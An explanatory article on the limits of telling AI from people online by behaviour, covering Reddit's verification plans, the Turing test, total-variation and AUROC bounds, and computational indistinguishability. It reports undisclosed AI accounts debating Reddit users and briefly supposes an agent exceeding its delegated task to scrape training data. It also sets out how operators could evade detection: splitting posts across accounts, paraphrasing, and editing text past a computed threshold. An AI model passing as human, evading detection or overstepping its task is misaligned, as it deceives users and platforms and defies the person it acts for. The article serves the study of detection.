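# Limits on telling AI from humans online by their behaviour

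## What does it mean to tell an AI from a human by behaviour?

Telling an AI from a human by behaviour means deciding whether an account or correspondent is a person or an AI system based only on what it writes and does. Forum moderators, teachers who read essays, shops that want to keep out automated buyers, and regulators who enforce a duty to disclose AI all have to do this. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) gave the task its best-known form, a guessing game over typed messages. Cryptographers later developed precise terms for the more general problem of how well anyone can tell which of two sources with similar output produced a particular piece.

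Reddit, a large discussion site, faces a practical version of this question every day. On 25 March 2026 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that the site would ask some accounts to show that a person runs them. According to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, the request goes to accounts with signs of automated posting, and Reddit may restrict those that do not pass. Suppose an account answers forty messages in ten minutes, in fluent paragraphs, at four in the morning. Reddit has the text, the posting times and any clicks and scrolling its pages recorded. The owner may be typing quickly, pasting in replies from a chatbot, or sleeping while a program runs the account. Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods* reports that the company says it wants to establish that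 a person runs the account without learning who that person is.

Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post that the University of Zurich had confirmed that one of its research projects on political polarisation used AI chatbots in online forums, including Reddit communities. Users of r/changemyview, a Reddit debate forum, had been arguing with AI accounts without being told.

### People, scripts and agents

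A bot is any automated client, even a script that repeats the same three steps every hour. An AI agent is a system with an AI model at its core that acts online by itself, for example by browsing, writing, filling in forms or buying things. By these definitions, every AI agent is a bot, but most bots of the past twenty years were not AI agents. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, distinguishes ordinary software, which follows instructions that a programmer fixed in advance, from an agent, which acts on decisions that its model makes as it runs.

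Some researchers use "bot" more narrowly. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) sort web traffic into humans, bots and AI agents, reasoning that a scripted bot repeats itself while an agent adapts to what is on the page.

Many agents are delegated, meaning that they act with the permission of an identifiable person, often from inside that person's own account. *Delegation Rights* (2026) describes such an agent as a proxy whose authority comes entirely from the account holder. It may read information, compare offers and draft messages, but only as far as the holder permits. This is awkward for a website because the account is genuine and belongs to a real customer, but no human is operating it. South observes that agents today often act indistinguishably from their users, which leaves it unclear who did what. The white paper proposes that the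 agent carry proof of what the user authorised, so that a service can tell agent from user and still know whom the agent works for.

### Transcripts, distinguishers and errors

The transcript is everything the judge observes in one encounter, including words, clicks and timing. A distinguisher is any person or program that reads a transcript and guesses whether it came from a human or an AI, such as a moderator relying on a hunch or a commercial detector.

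The standard measure of a distinguisher is its advantage, a term from cryptography. Reyzin (2019), in *Lecture Notes on Indistinguishability*, defines it as the gap between how often a test gives a certain answer for one source and how often it gives that answer for the other. For a distinguisher $D$ that answers "human" or "AI", this is

$$\text{Adv}(D) = \big|\Pr[D = \text{human} \mid \text{human source}] - \Pr[D = \text{human} \mid \text{AI source}]\big|.$$

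An advantage of 0 means the answers carry no information about the source, and 1 means they separate the sources perfectly. The definition uses the absolute value because a user can reverse the answers of a test that is always wrong, which makes it as useful as one that is always right.

If a detector labels 900 of 1,000 accounts run by people as human, and 300 of 1,000 accounts run by AI as human, its advantage is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. It mislabels 100 people as AI, a false-positive rate of 10%, and 300 AIs as human, a miss rate of 30%. Subtracting both error rates from 1 also gives the advantage. If the detector required stronger evidence before labelling an account as AI, it might label 990 of the people and 390 of the AIs as human. Its advantage would still be 0.60 and it would still be correct on 1,600 of the 2,000 accounts, but it would mislabel 10 people instead of 100 and miss 390 AIs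 instead of 300. A detector that labels every account as human never mislabels a person, but its advantage is 0. Which of the first two versions is better for a website depends on what the website does to the accounts it flags.

An advantage is always specific to one distinguisher and one pair of sources. A poor score for one test proves little about the sources, since a better test may exist. LibreTexts' *Indistinguishability* therefore defines two sources as indistinguishable only if no efficient program has more than a negligible advantage. The largest advantage any distinguisher can have, efficient or not, is the total variation distance between the sources. The advantage depends just as much on which sources are compared, and Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that there is no single source called human writing. A schoolchild in an exam and a novelist on the fifteenth version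 of a paragraph write very differently, and a detector that separates one of them from a chatbot may fail on the other.

### The imitation game

Turing began with a game for three people. From a separate room, an interrogator questions a man and a woman, whom he knows only as X and Y, and has to say which is which. The man tries to mislead him and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes a simpler version, in which the interrogator questions one person and one machine, knows that one of them is a machine, and must say which.

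Turing meant the game to replace the question "Can machines think?", and Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, describes it as a test of human-level intelligence. Whether a program is intelligent doesn't matter to a website, since an unintelligent program that passes for a customer causes as much trouble as an intelligent one. But Turing's limits on the evidence are still relevant. He wanted typed answers so that tone of voice could not help the interrogator, and he ruled out seeing or touching the players in order to separate intellectual capacities from physical ones. The interrogator could still use timing. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the respondent pauses for about 30 seconds before answering 105621, which is wrong by 100. Turing remarked that slowness and bad arithmetic would immediately give away a man pretending to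 be a machine, so a machine would have to fake both to pass as a man.

Turing also forecast that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. The percentage and the length of the test are adjustable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, though people often treat his figures as the pass mark. A machine could meet the forecast exactly and still be far from indistinguishable from a person. If X is equally likely to be the person or the machine, guessing gives 50%, while 70% corresponds to an advantage of 0.4, meaning that the interrogator is 40 percentage points more likely to call X the machine when it is the machine than when it is the person.

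The interrogator in this game compares two players side by side, and the human player tries to help him. But Reddit mostly sees one account at a time, and the account's owner may not want to answer questions.

### Three kinds of evidence

Sometimes the judge has only a finished text, such as an essay, a product review or a letter to a legislator. Schnell calls this Turing's game played backward. The judge can't question the source and has to infer from the text how it was produced.

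A judge who can question a respondent is better placed than one who cannot. She can follow up an odd answer, return to an inconsistency, or drop a line of questioning that yields nothing. She can still use a fixed list of questions, so being able to adapt cannot make her best test worse. A CAPTCHA, an automated test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, is a very short interrogation of this sort. Schnell gives the example of a teacher who has doubts about a student's essay. She can ask why the student chose a certain example, or add an unexpected assumption and see whether the argument still holds. These questions test whether the student understands the essay, which is not quite the same as whether he wrote it, though the teacher may care more about his understanding.

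Websites often hold records of behaviour that contain little language. Choudhary and colleagues log timestamped pointer movements, button presses and releases, keystrokes and scrolling in a browser. From the log they compute measures such as how directly the pointer travels, how long a click lasts and how much the pauses between actions vary. One of their initial hypotheses was that agents pause while the model processes the page, then send a burst of commands.

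A log like this is evidence about how input reached the browser, which may not show who chose the words. If someone pastes a chatbot's answer into a comment box by hand, the log records human clicks even though a machine wrote the text. An agent that posts text its owner wrote leaves a record of automated input. Findings about text detectors therefore need further argument before they can be applied to browser logs or live questioning.

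### Four questions about one account

Suppose Reddit's software flags the four-in-the-morning account as probably automated. At least four questions are now open, and people easily slide from one to the next:

- Does this behaviour resemble a human's?
- What produced it?
- Which person is accountable for it?
- Did anyone break the rules?

Schnell makes nearly the same distinctions, which he calls distinguishability, attribution, authentication and compliance. Authentication, in his sense, concerns what evidence connects a particular work to a particular person, which is usually the first step towards holding that person to account. The claim becomes stronger with each step from "this passage has features of machine text" to "this student used AI" to "this student cheated", and each step needs further evidence or assumptions.

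On Reddit, whether a post looks machine-written, whether a person is responsible for it, and whether it breaks the rules are separate questions. An account owner who pastes in chatbot replies is posting machine-like text, but a person chose to post it and can answer for it. Reddit as a whole allows this, but PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) notes that individual communities can set their own standards for AI-generated content, so the same comment can be allowed in one forum and forbidden in another. Reddit also permits openly automated accounts that carry its "[App]" label, but prohibits spam even when a person types it by hand.

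Whether an agent seems human has even less to do with whether it follows the rules when it acts on a person's behalf. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that someone who is entitled to use a service should normally be free to send an authenticated agent in their place. Even on that view, the agent does wrong if it goes beyond the task it was given, for example by scraping training data for the company that provides its model. How human the agent seems does not show whether it has kept to that task.

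### Text that a person and an AI write in turns

The question of what produced a comment may have no one-word answer. For example, a person might write a rough paragraph making a point and have a model expand it into a full draft. The person then cuts half, rebuilds the reasoning and adds an anecdote, the model corrects the grammar, and the person posts the result. The comment is AI-written if the test is whether a model chose any of the words, or whether a model wrote the first full draft. It is human-written if the test is where the main argument came from. If the test is who chose most of the words, someone would have to count them, and the finished comment does not show who chose which words.

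Whoever builds a detector has to pick one of these definitions to label the examples. In Schnell's notation, a rule $g$ turns the full history $Z$ of a text into a label $Y = g(Z)$, and the detector estimates $Y$ from the finished text $X$ alone. It can do that very accurately and still be useless to a teacher whose policy is based on a different $g$. Neither "human" nor "AI" describes the history of Schnell's own article. He gave the problem to GPT-5.6 Pro, an OpenAI model, which proposed structures and titles and generated portions of early drafts. He then rewrote most sections, with occasional language editing from a second model, and had AI models criticise the manuscript before he submitted it. The question "Who is accountable?" still has a clear answer, because Schnell takes full responsibility for the text.

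An account can also mix human and automated actions. PPC Land describes a moderator who runs a script for repetitive chores but makes every comment, post and vote by hand. That moderator's account could still get the "[App]" label. Huffman indicated that Reddit would try to separate fully automated accounts from those where a person keeps meaningful control. That distinction depends on who is in charge, which could differ between two accounts with very similar transcripts.

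A limit on judging resemblance therefore need not limit what anyone can find out about origin, accountability or compliance. If an AI's transcripts were so close to people's that no distinguisher had a noticeable advantage, Reddit could still ask for a passkey (a login credential that someone unlocks on their own device) or a personhood credential (a digital proof that an issuer enrolled its holder as a real person). A school could watch the student write, and an AI company could sign a record of what its model produced. Each of these measures adds evidence that the transcript lacks, but each has gaps. Reddit, quoted in Biometric Update, says a passkey shows only that "a human probably did something", and Schnell cautions that a valid signature does not make the signed history true or complete. But where behaviour is the only evidence, as with an unsigned essay from a stranger, a limit on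 judging resemblance also limits what anyone can conclude about what produced it, and so limits the support for any accusation based on that conclusion.

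## How accurate can the best possible test be?

If people and AI are equally common among the accounts a judge sees, the best possible test is right (1 + TV)/2 of the time, where TV is the total variation distance between human and AI transcripts. A TV of 0 gives 50% accuracy, 0.4 gives 70%, the figure in Turing's forecast, and only a TV of 1 gives 100%. The formula is a standard result in statistical decision theory.

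Write $P_H(x)$ for the probability that a person produces transcript $x$, and $P_A(x)$ for the probability that the AI does. Suppose the judge knows both numbers for every possible transcript and can compute anything she likes. When she sees $x$, she should name whichever source produces $x$ more often, because both sources were equally likely before she looked. The chance that $x$ turns up and she gets it right is then half of the larger number, so her overall accuracy is

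$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_x \max\{P_H(x),\,P_A(x)\}.$$

The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the gap between them. Each source's probabilities add up to 1, and TV is half the total of all the gaps $|P_H(x)-P_A(x)|$, so the accuracy comes to

$$\frac{1}{2}\,(1+\text{TV}).$$

(This agrees with the definition of TV as the largest advantage. The judge answers "human" exactly where $P_H$ is larger, so her advantage is the total of the gaps in that region. The gaps in the other region have the same total, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1.)

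Suppose the phrase "happy to help" appears in 50% of human messages and 60% of AI messages, and the messages don't differ in any other way. The gap is 0.1 both for messages with the phrase and for messages without it, so TV is 0.1. The best rule is to answer "AI" when the phrase appears and "human" otherwise. This is right for 60% of AI messages and 50% of human messages, or 55% overall.

Error-free detection needs a TV of exactly 1, and Schnell points out that this requires that no text could come from both sources. That condition fails because a person and an AI could both write the same polite two-line email. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) uses the same identity to argue that perfect AI detection is mathematically impossible. This is true but fairly weak, since a test that errs once in a million cases is also imperfect. The size of the gap between TV and 1 matters much more than the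 fact that there is one.

The formula assumes an even mix of people and AI. If one account in a hundred is AI, a judge who always answers "human" is right 99% of the time, so high accuracy means little, although TV stays the same. It also assumes unlimited computing power, so a real judge may be much less accurate than the formula predicts.

### Choosing the questions

A judge who can ask questions partly controls what the two sources will produce. Schnell writes $\pi$ for a questioning strategy, a rule that picks each question in light of the exchange so far. Any given strategy leads to one distribution of complete transcripts when the respondent is a person and another when it is an AI, and the identity applies to that pair. The judge then picks the strategy that makes TV largest, which gives a best accuracy of

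$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(1+\sup_{\pi}\,\text{TV}(P_H^{\pi},P_A^{\pi})\Big),$$

where "sup" means the largest value that any strategy reaches or comes arbitrarily close to.

Suppose half of the humans and half of the AIs claim to be nurses, and the rest claim to be carpenters. A question about the claimed trade separates humans from AIs with a TV of 0.4, while everyone answers "no idea" to a question about the other trade. A judge who fixes two questions in advance might ask for the respondent's trade and then ask something about nursing. Her second question matches the claimed trade only half the time, so her TV is 0.2 and her accuracy is 60%. A judge who chooses the second question after hearing the first answer can always ask about the claimed trade, so her TV is 0.4 and her accuracy is 70%.

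Adaptive questions do not always help this much. *Discrimination of two channels by adaptive methods* (Hayashi, 2008) considered a judge who knows both sources completely, where each answer depends only on the question just asked. Her errors shrink exponentially as the number of questions grows, and Hayashi proved that adapting the questions does not improve the rate. For the standard measures of error, she can repeat the single best question. But conversation does not fit this condition well, because a respondent remembers what came before. *Amortized Channel Divergence for Asymptotic Quantum Channel Discrimination* (Wilde, Berta and colleagues, 2018) notes that even in Hayashi's setting, adapting can help when the number of questions is limited. *Composite Classical and Quantum Channel Discrimination* (2023) found that adapting can bring a benefit that persists as the number of questions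 grows when the judge knows only that each source belongs to some family of possible sources, which is closer to what a moderator knows about an account.

### One text or many

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues applied total variation to AI-text detectors in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (March 2023) and reached a pessimistic conclusion. They state their result in terms of AUROC, a common measure of detector performance. Most detectors give each text a score, and the user picks a cutoff above which to call a text AI. A lower cutoff catches more AI text but also flags more human text. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of AI texts caught against the false-positive rate for every possible cutoff, and AUROC is the area under it. This area equals the chance that a random AI text scores higher than a random human text, with ties counted as half. It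 is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

At any cutoff, the share of AI texts caught can exceed the false-positive rate by at most TV, and it can't exceed 1. So the ROC curve stays under a line that starts at height TV, climbs at 45 degrees and goes flat once it reaches 1. The area under that line is the bound:

$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2}+\text{TV}-\frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}.$$

With a TV of 0.1, a detector's AUROC is at most 0.595. Sadasivan and colleagues note that even the best detector stays under 0.7 when TV is below 0.2. They also consider a plagiarism checker meant to catch more than 90% of AI essays while flagging fewer than 1% of human ones. That requires a TV of at least 0.89, so no checker can do it if the two sources overlap by even slightly more than 11%.

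For many pairs of sources, the best possible AUROC is below the bound. In the phrase example, TV is 0.1, so the bound is 0.595, but the best AUROC is 0.55. Sadasivan and colleagues show only that for any human source there is some AI source for which the bound is exact.

A month later, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), from the same university department, replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. They argued that detection is nearly always possible if the judge can collect several samples, such as the posts on a Twitter account. If the posts are independent and all come from one source, and the TV for a single post is above zero, the TV between $n$ human posts and $n$ AI posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as $n$ grows. The number of posts needed to reach a given AUROC grows roughly as $1/\text{TV}^2$, where TV is the value for a single post. In their experiment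 with text from GPT-2, a 2019 model, giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%.

Both results are correct, and they use the same inequality. Chakraborty and colleagues take the bound from the first paper and replace the TV of one post with the TV of $n$ posts. The two groups disagree about which situation is typical. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that more advanced models imitate a given kind of human text more closely, so TV shrinks over time. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that some difference always remains and that the judge can get more text. A teacher with one essay is in the first situation, and a platform with three years of someone's posts may be in the second.

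The second result applies only when the additional samples are text that the TV figure doesn't already cover. Chakraborty and colleagues sometimes count sentences as samples, but splitting a 300-word essay with a TV of 0.1 into twenty sentences doesn't make it easier to classify, because the essay's TV already includes everything its sentences reveal.

### The phrase in 265 messages

Suppose "happy to help" is still the only difference, and the judge counts how many of an account's messages contain it. If the messages are independent, her best accuracy is about 63% with 10 messages and about 84% with 100. With 265 messages, the count averages 132.5 for a human account and 159 for an AI account, with a standard deviation of about 8 in both cases. If she calls the account AI when the count is 146 or more, the cutoff is about 1.65 standard deviations from each average, and both error rates are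 about 5%.

When TV is 0.1, a test sometimes needs only dozens of messages rather than hundreds. Suppose, for example, that 10% of AI messages contain a phrase that no person ever writes. TV is again 0.1, and one message again gives 55% accuracy. But a single appearance of the phrase proves that the sender is an AI, and the chance that an AI sends 29 messages without it is 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%. So 29 messages are enough to catch more than 95% of AIs with no false positives. The $1/\text{TV}^2$ rule describes the hard case, where AIs and people do the same things at slightly different rates, so no single message is strong evidence.

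Real detectors use many features at once. *Sharp bounds on aggregate expert error* (2024) analyses yes-or-no signals that differ in quality and are independent given the source, AI or human. The lowest possible error again depends on a total variation distance, here between the joint distribution of the signals for AI and that for humans. This distance is hard to compute exactly.

The judge also doesn't have to commit in advance to reading 265 messages. *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2024) describes a test that reads texts from one source as they arrive and stops once it has enough evidence to declare the source an AI. It limits both the probability of wrongly declaring a human to be an AI and the expected time to detect an AI. The test needs a score whose average differs between human and AI text. Two people's averages also differ,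 so one version ignores differences below a chosen tolerance. An AI whose average stays within that tolerance counts as human.

The 95% figure depends on generous assumptions. An operator who wants to post 265 messages can post five from each of 53 accounts. If the judge doesn't know that the accounts belong together, her best accuracy on each is 59%.

Messages from one account are also rarely independent. If they come in conversations of ten, and either all ten contain the phrase or none do, then 265 messages give the judge about as much information as 26 independent ones, and she needs 2,650. Chakraborty and colleagues show in a second theorem that, for dependent text, the required number grows with the size of the dependent groups and the strength of the dependence. In the extreme case, each account either always uses the phrase or never does. If half of all people and 60% of AI accounts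 always use it, the judge learns nothing after the first message, so her accuracy stays at 55% however many more she reads.

An operator may also lower the AI's rate. At 51%, the judge needs about 27,000 messages for the same error rates. At exactly 50%, no number of messages helps, provided that the AI's messages don't differ from the human's in any other way. Chakraborty and colleagues doubt that a model can match human writing exactly, because people vary so much. When they paraphrased the AI text in their experiments, detection fell by about 15% but still improved with length, so the paraphrased text still differed from human writing.

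*Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026; a different Chakraborty) calculates how much editing makes AI text undetectable. In its model, text is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token depends on a limited number of earlier ones. At each position, an editor has probability $\varepsilon$ of replacing the AI's token with one of the editor's choosing. Detection becomes impossible once $\varepsilon$ reaches $1-e^{-D_0}$. For each human source, some token has the largest ratio of the AI's use to that source's use, and $D_0$ is the logarithm of the smallest of these ratios across human sources. Below the threshold, tests exist whose two worst-case error rates both tend to zero as the text gets longer. At or above it, the two rates add up to at least 1 at every length, which is no better than guessing.

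In the phrase example, the AI overuses the phrase by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, so the threshold is 1 − 1/1.2, or one message in six. Replacing a sixth of the messages with ones that lack the phrase lowers the rate from 60% to exactly 50%. Nobody knows the threshold for real text. Li and colleagues acknowledge that even running their best test would require knowing the whole class of human sources and the amount of editing, and a detector's user usually knows neither.

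### Many human sources and many AI sources

So far "human" has meant one source with one set of probabilities. But people write in very different ways, and an AI model's output depends on its version, prompt, sampling settings and any later revision. Schnell therefore replaces the two distributions with two families of distributions, one for humans and one for AI. A test that works for everyone must separate every plausible human source from every plausible AI source, so its worst-case performance is limited by the TV between the closest human and AI sources.

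Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, applies this to a university that has one essay from each student and doesn't know how that student normally writes. If the false-positive rate must be at most $\alpha$ for every student, the detector can catch at most a fraction $\alpha + \delta$ of AI essays, where $\delta$ is the TV between the AI and the student who writes most like it. If $\alpha$ is 0.01 and $\delta$ is 0.05, the detector catches at most 6% of AI essays.

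The university could accept more false accusations instead. Suppose that 10% of students write within a TV of 0.05 of the AI, and the detector catches 80% of AI essays. Each of those students then has at least a 75% chance of being flagged for honest work. Even if the detector never flags anyone else, that is at least 7.5% of all honest essays, or 750 in 10,000. Garland chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured how many students write that close to an AI. The problem can arise even if AI never improves, as long as the student body is varied enough.

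In fact the closest pair gives only an upper limit, and the truth can be worse. Imagine two people, one who uses the phrase in every message and one who never uses it, and an AI that uses it half the time. From a single message, the TV between the AI and either person is 0.5, so a judge who knew which of them she was comparing with the AI could be right 75% of the time. If she doesn't know, she can do nothing useful. Flagging messages with the phrase always flags the first person, and flagging messages without it always flags the second. An even mixture of the two people looks exactly like the AI. Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2026), in *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses*, give the exact condition: a test that beats guessing in the worst case exists only if all *mixtures* of sources on one side stay a positive distance from all mixtures on the other. (The theorem for ordinary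 cases goes back to Le Cam, and Kraft published it in 1955. Larsson and colleagues remove a technical restriction.)

A second message from the same account lets the judge check for consistency. Each of the two people is consistent, but half the time the AI uses the phrase in only one of the two messages. A judge who flags only inconsistent accounts therefore catches half of the AIs and no people. A long record has two benefits. It adds evidence about the source, and it helps the judge work out which kind of person the account would belong to if it were human. Garland's suggestion that universities build writing profiles from several submissions relies on the second benefit, since a profile lets them compare new work with that student's own writing instead of with students' writing in general.

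A website may not need a universal test if it only cares about average accuracy and knows the mix of people who use it. It can then treat that mix as a single human source and go back to the simple formula. However, average accuracy can be high even when one group of users gets most of the false positives. The average also holds only for the mix that the website measured, and AI operators can change their side of it by trying several models and prompts and keeping whichever passes most often. The closest pair is then more than a theoretical worst case, because operators have a reason to look for it.

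### What nobody has measured

These theorems take the TV as given, and there is no practical way to compute it directly for a deployed model. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce 50,000³⁰⁰ different passages of 300 tokens, a number with about 1,400 digits. Almost none of those passages will ever appear in a sample, so the TV can't be estimated by counting how often each one occurs.

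A detector's accuracy gives a lower bound on TV but no upper bound. If a detector is right a fraction $a$ of the time on an even mix of human and AI texts, then TV is at least $2a-1$. Leaving sampling error aside, 90% accuracy therefore means that TV is at least 0.8 for the texts tested. An accuracy of 55% means only that TV is at least 0.1. The true value could still be 0.95 if the detector uses the wrong features.

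This also weakens the evidence that better models come closer to human text. Sadasivan and colleagues call estimating the true TV "extremely challenging" and offer two partial substitutes. In the first, they created artificial text with sequences of three tokens, for which they could calculate TV exactly, and found that larger neural networks came closer to the source. In the second, they sorted all tokens into five groups, replaced each token with its group, and found that larger versions of GPT-2 came closer to web text. But grouping tokens can only hide differences, so apart from sampling error the second method gives a lower bound on TV, which could fall while the true TV stayed the same.

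An upper bound would have to come from somewhere else. One candidate is Pinsker's inequality, which *Uncertainty in Authorship* cites:

$$\text{TV} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,D_{\text{KL}}(P_H\,\|\,P_A)}.$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much worse the AI model predicts human text than the true human probabilities would. Training a language model to predict human text reduces this divergence, but the error measured during training also includes the unpredictability of human writing itself, and nobody knows how large that part is. The divergence also adds up over a text. At 0.02 per token, the inequality limits TV to 0.5 after 25 tokens, but after 100 tokens the limit is 1, which TV can never exceed anyway. A chatbot's output also need not stay close to the human text that its underlying model learned to predict, because further training and prompts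 change how it writes.

Conversation is harder still, because the distance depends on every question the judge might ask. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) define a strict form of imitation in which one agent's output stays within a small TV of another's in every possible context. They concede that there is "no good way to test it", since there can be infinitely many contexts. In their practical version, one particular agent acts as judge, choosing the questions and making the guess. Its success rate gives only a lower bound on the largest TV, because another judge might ask better questions.

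## When can no feasible test tell a model from the people it imitates?

No feasible test can tell a model from people if the two are computationally indistinguishable, meaning that any test with limited computing resources has at most a tiny advantage over guessing. A test with unlimited resources might still separate them. Cryptographers deliberately build pairs of sources that have a total variation distance (TV) of 1, yet every practical test on them does barely better than guessing.

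### Different sources that look the same

The idea comes from encryption. Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, wanted a scheme in which an adversary who knows the encryption method and sees an encrypted message learns nothing about the original. Dodis and Ruhl (1999), in *GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited*, credit them with two definitions of this goal and give a short proof that the two are equivalent. Semantic security means that an efficient adversary learns nothing about the original from the encrypted message. Indistinguishability means that no efficient adversary can tell encryptions of one message from encryptions of another.

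The scheme in Goldwasser and Micali's *Probabilistic Encryption* encrypts one bit at a time. In a toy version using the number 21, the sender encrypts a 0 by picking at random from 1, 4 and 16, each a remainder that a square number can leave when divided by 21. To encrypt a 1, the sender picks at random from 5, 17 and 20, which no square leaves. The lists don't overlap, so the total variation distance (TV) between encrypted 0s and encrypted 1s is exactly 1. Anyone can write out both lists for 21, but the real scheme uses a number hundreds of digits long, the product of two secret primes. Someone who knows the primes can sort the encrypted bits quickly, but nobody knows an efficient way to do it without them.

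In these definitions, an efficient program's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the key length $n$, such as $n^3$. A negligible advantage eventually falls below $1/n^c$ for every $c$. Both terms describe what happens as $n$ grows, but a deployed chatbot has no $n$. A claim about a chatbot therefore has to use fixed numbers, for example that no program below a certain size has an advantage above 0.01.

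A negligible advantage on one message stays negligible over a long record. Someone could turn a test that works on a batch of independent messages into a test of one message by filling the rest of the batch with samples of known origin. The advantage on a batch is therefore at most the number of messages times the best advantage on one. If the best advantage on one message is $2^{-80}$, the advantage on a billion messages is less than one in $10^{15}$. An advantage of 0.1 per message does build up, as the example with 265 messages showed.

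Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali extended the idea to a tester who asks questions. In *How to Construct Random Functions*, the tester chooses inputs to a function, sees the outputs, and must decide whether they come from an efficient program or independent coin flips. The paper notes the analogy with the Turing test.

### Predicting the next bit

Andrew Yao found a link between telling sources apart and predicting them, which matters here because language models are predictors. Suppose a generator produces strings of $k$ bits that are meant to look like coin flips. If a program can correctly guess some bit from the earlier ones with probability $1/2+\varepsilon$, a distinguisher can run that program and check its guess. The guess is right half the time on real coin flips, so the distinguisher's advantage is $\varepsilon$.

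Conversely, though less obviously, if some efficient test can tell whole strings from coin flips with advantage $\varepsilon$, then some efficient program can predict one of the bits with probability at least $1/2+\varepsilon/k$. Reyzin writes in *Notes for BU CAS CS 538* that, as far as he knows, Yao found the proof after his 1982 paper appeared and never published it.

The proof uses mixed strings, in which the first $i$ bits come from the generator and the rest from coin flips. As $i$ goes from 0 to $k$, the strings change from pure coin flips to pure generator output, and the rate at which the test outputs "generator" changes by $\varepsilon$. At least one of the $k$ steps accounts for at least $\varepsilon/k$ of this change. The strings before and after that step differ only in where one bit comes from, so the test can be used to predict that bit. A program takes the generator's earlier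 bits, adds a random guess for the next one, fills the rest with coin flips, and runs the test. It keeps the guess if the test outputs "generator" and reverses it otherwise. With $k = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the prediction is right at least 50.1% of the time.

### The lookup table

For any conversation of limited length, some program can imitate a given person perfectly. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) discusses a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. It stores a sensible reply to anything an interrogator could type at any point in an hour of conversation. The replies might be modelled on what Block's fictional Aunt Bertha would have said. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply, without doing any thinking.

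Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, uses the same table to narrow down what a sceptic about AI can claim. He supposes that two people never exchange more than $10^{20}$ bits before one decides that the other is conscious. The number of possible conversations is then finite, and so is the table. If the table stores the probability of each reply rather than a single reply, and the machine samples from those probabilities, its TV distance from the person can be as small as anyone likes. A computer could therefore pass the Turing test in principle, and a sceptic has to argue about how much memory, time or program length it would need.

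The table needs far too much memory. Shieber generously estimates that the universe can store one bit in every cube $10^{-35}$ metres wide, or about $10^{184}$ bits, which he rounds up to $10^{200}$. English carries roughly one bit per character, so the number of plausible messages doubles with every character and passes $10^{200}$ at about 670 characters. That is around 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. A tighter physical limit of $10^{120}$ bits reduces the length to about 80 words. Even if the first estimate were too low by a factor of $10^{1000}$, a conversation of 800 words would still be too long for the table.

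### The Turing test as an interactive proof

A smaller table could hold replies to only some questions, and a judge has time to ask only a few. Shieber argues that a few are enough, by analogy with interactive proofs in computer science. In these, a verifier with limited computing power becomes convinced of a claim by questioning a prover she doesn't trust.

Suppose the prover claims that two large networks of points and lines differ in more than how their points are labelled. The verifier secretly picks one, scrambles its labels, and asks the prover which one it picked. If the networks really differ, a capable prover can always tell. If they are the same, the scrambled copy contains no clue, so the prover is right half the time. The chance that a false claim survives 20 rounds is about one in a million.

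Shieber applies this kind of reasoning to conversation. If a judge draws $k$ questions at random from all possible ones and gets sensible answers to at least 75%, the chance that the machine could handle less than half of all possible questions is below $e^{-k/16}$. That is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and 1 in $10^{27}$ for 1,000. A machine that relied on memorised replies would need to store them for half of all possible questions, which is more than the universe could hold. Passing the test therefore rules out a table of memorised replies, although it doesn't show which compact method the machine uses instead.

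Shieber points out that an interactive proof convinces only the verifier. By analogy, a published transcript of such a test proves little to other people, because they can't tell whether the judge and the programmer agreed on the questions beforehand. A player can also cheat by relaying messages. In Block's example, someone who doesn't know how to play chess seems brilliant by playing two grandmasters at once and copying each one's moves to the other.

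In *A Formalization of the Turing Test*, Bradford and Wollowski (1994) modelled the test as an interactive proof system. They limited the computer to problems solvable in polynomial time, and assumed that the human player and the questioner have no such limit. Complexity theorists had already proved that if two classes of problems, PSPACE and NEXPTIME, are different, a limited judge can verify more with the help of two powerful provers who can't communicate than with one. (PSPACE contains the problems that a machine can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. NEXPTIME also contains problems whose solutions can be exponentially long.) Bradford and Wollowski concluded that if the classes differ, and people have the powers assumed, the test can identify the computer with as little error as the judge wants.

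Their analysis gave them a way to translate a claim about the Turing test into a claim about which problems people can solve. They didn't claim that the test works. Shieber finds it unclear what their analysis implies because its assumptions are so strong, and the assumption about people does look wrong. Aaronson sees no reason to believe that people can efficiently solve the problems that complexity theorists regard as intractable. Computers are better than people at factoring large numbers, for instance.

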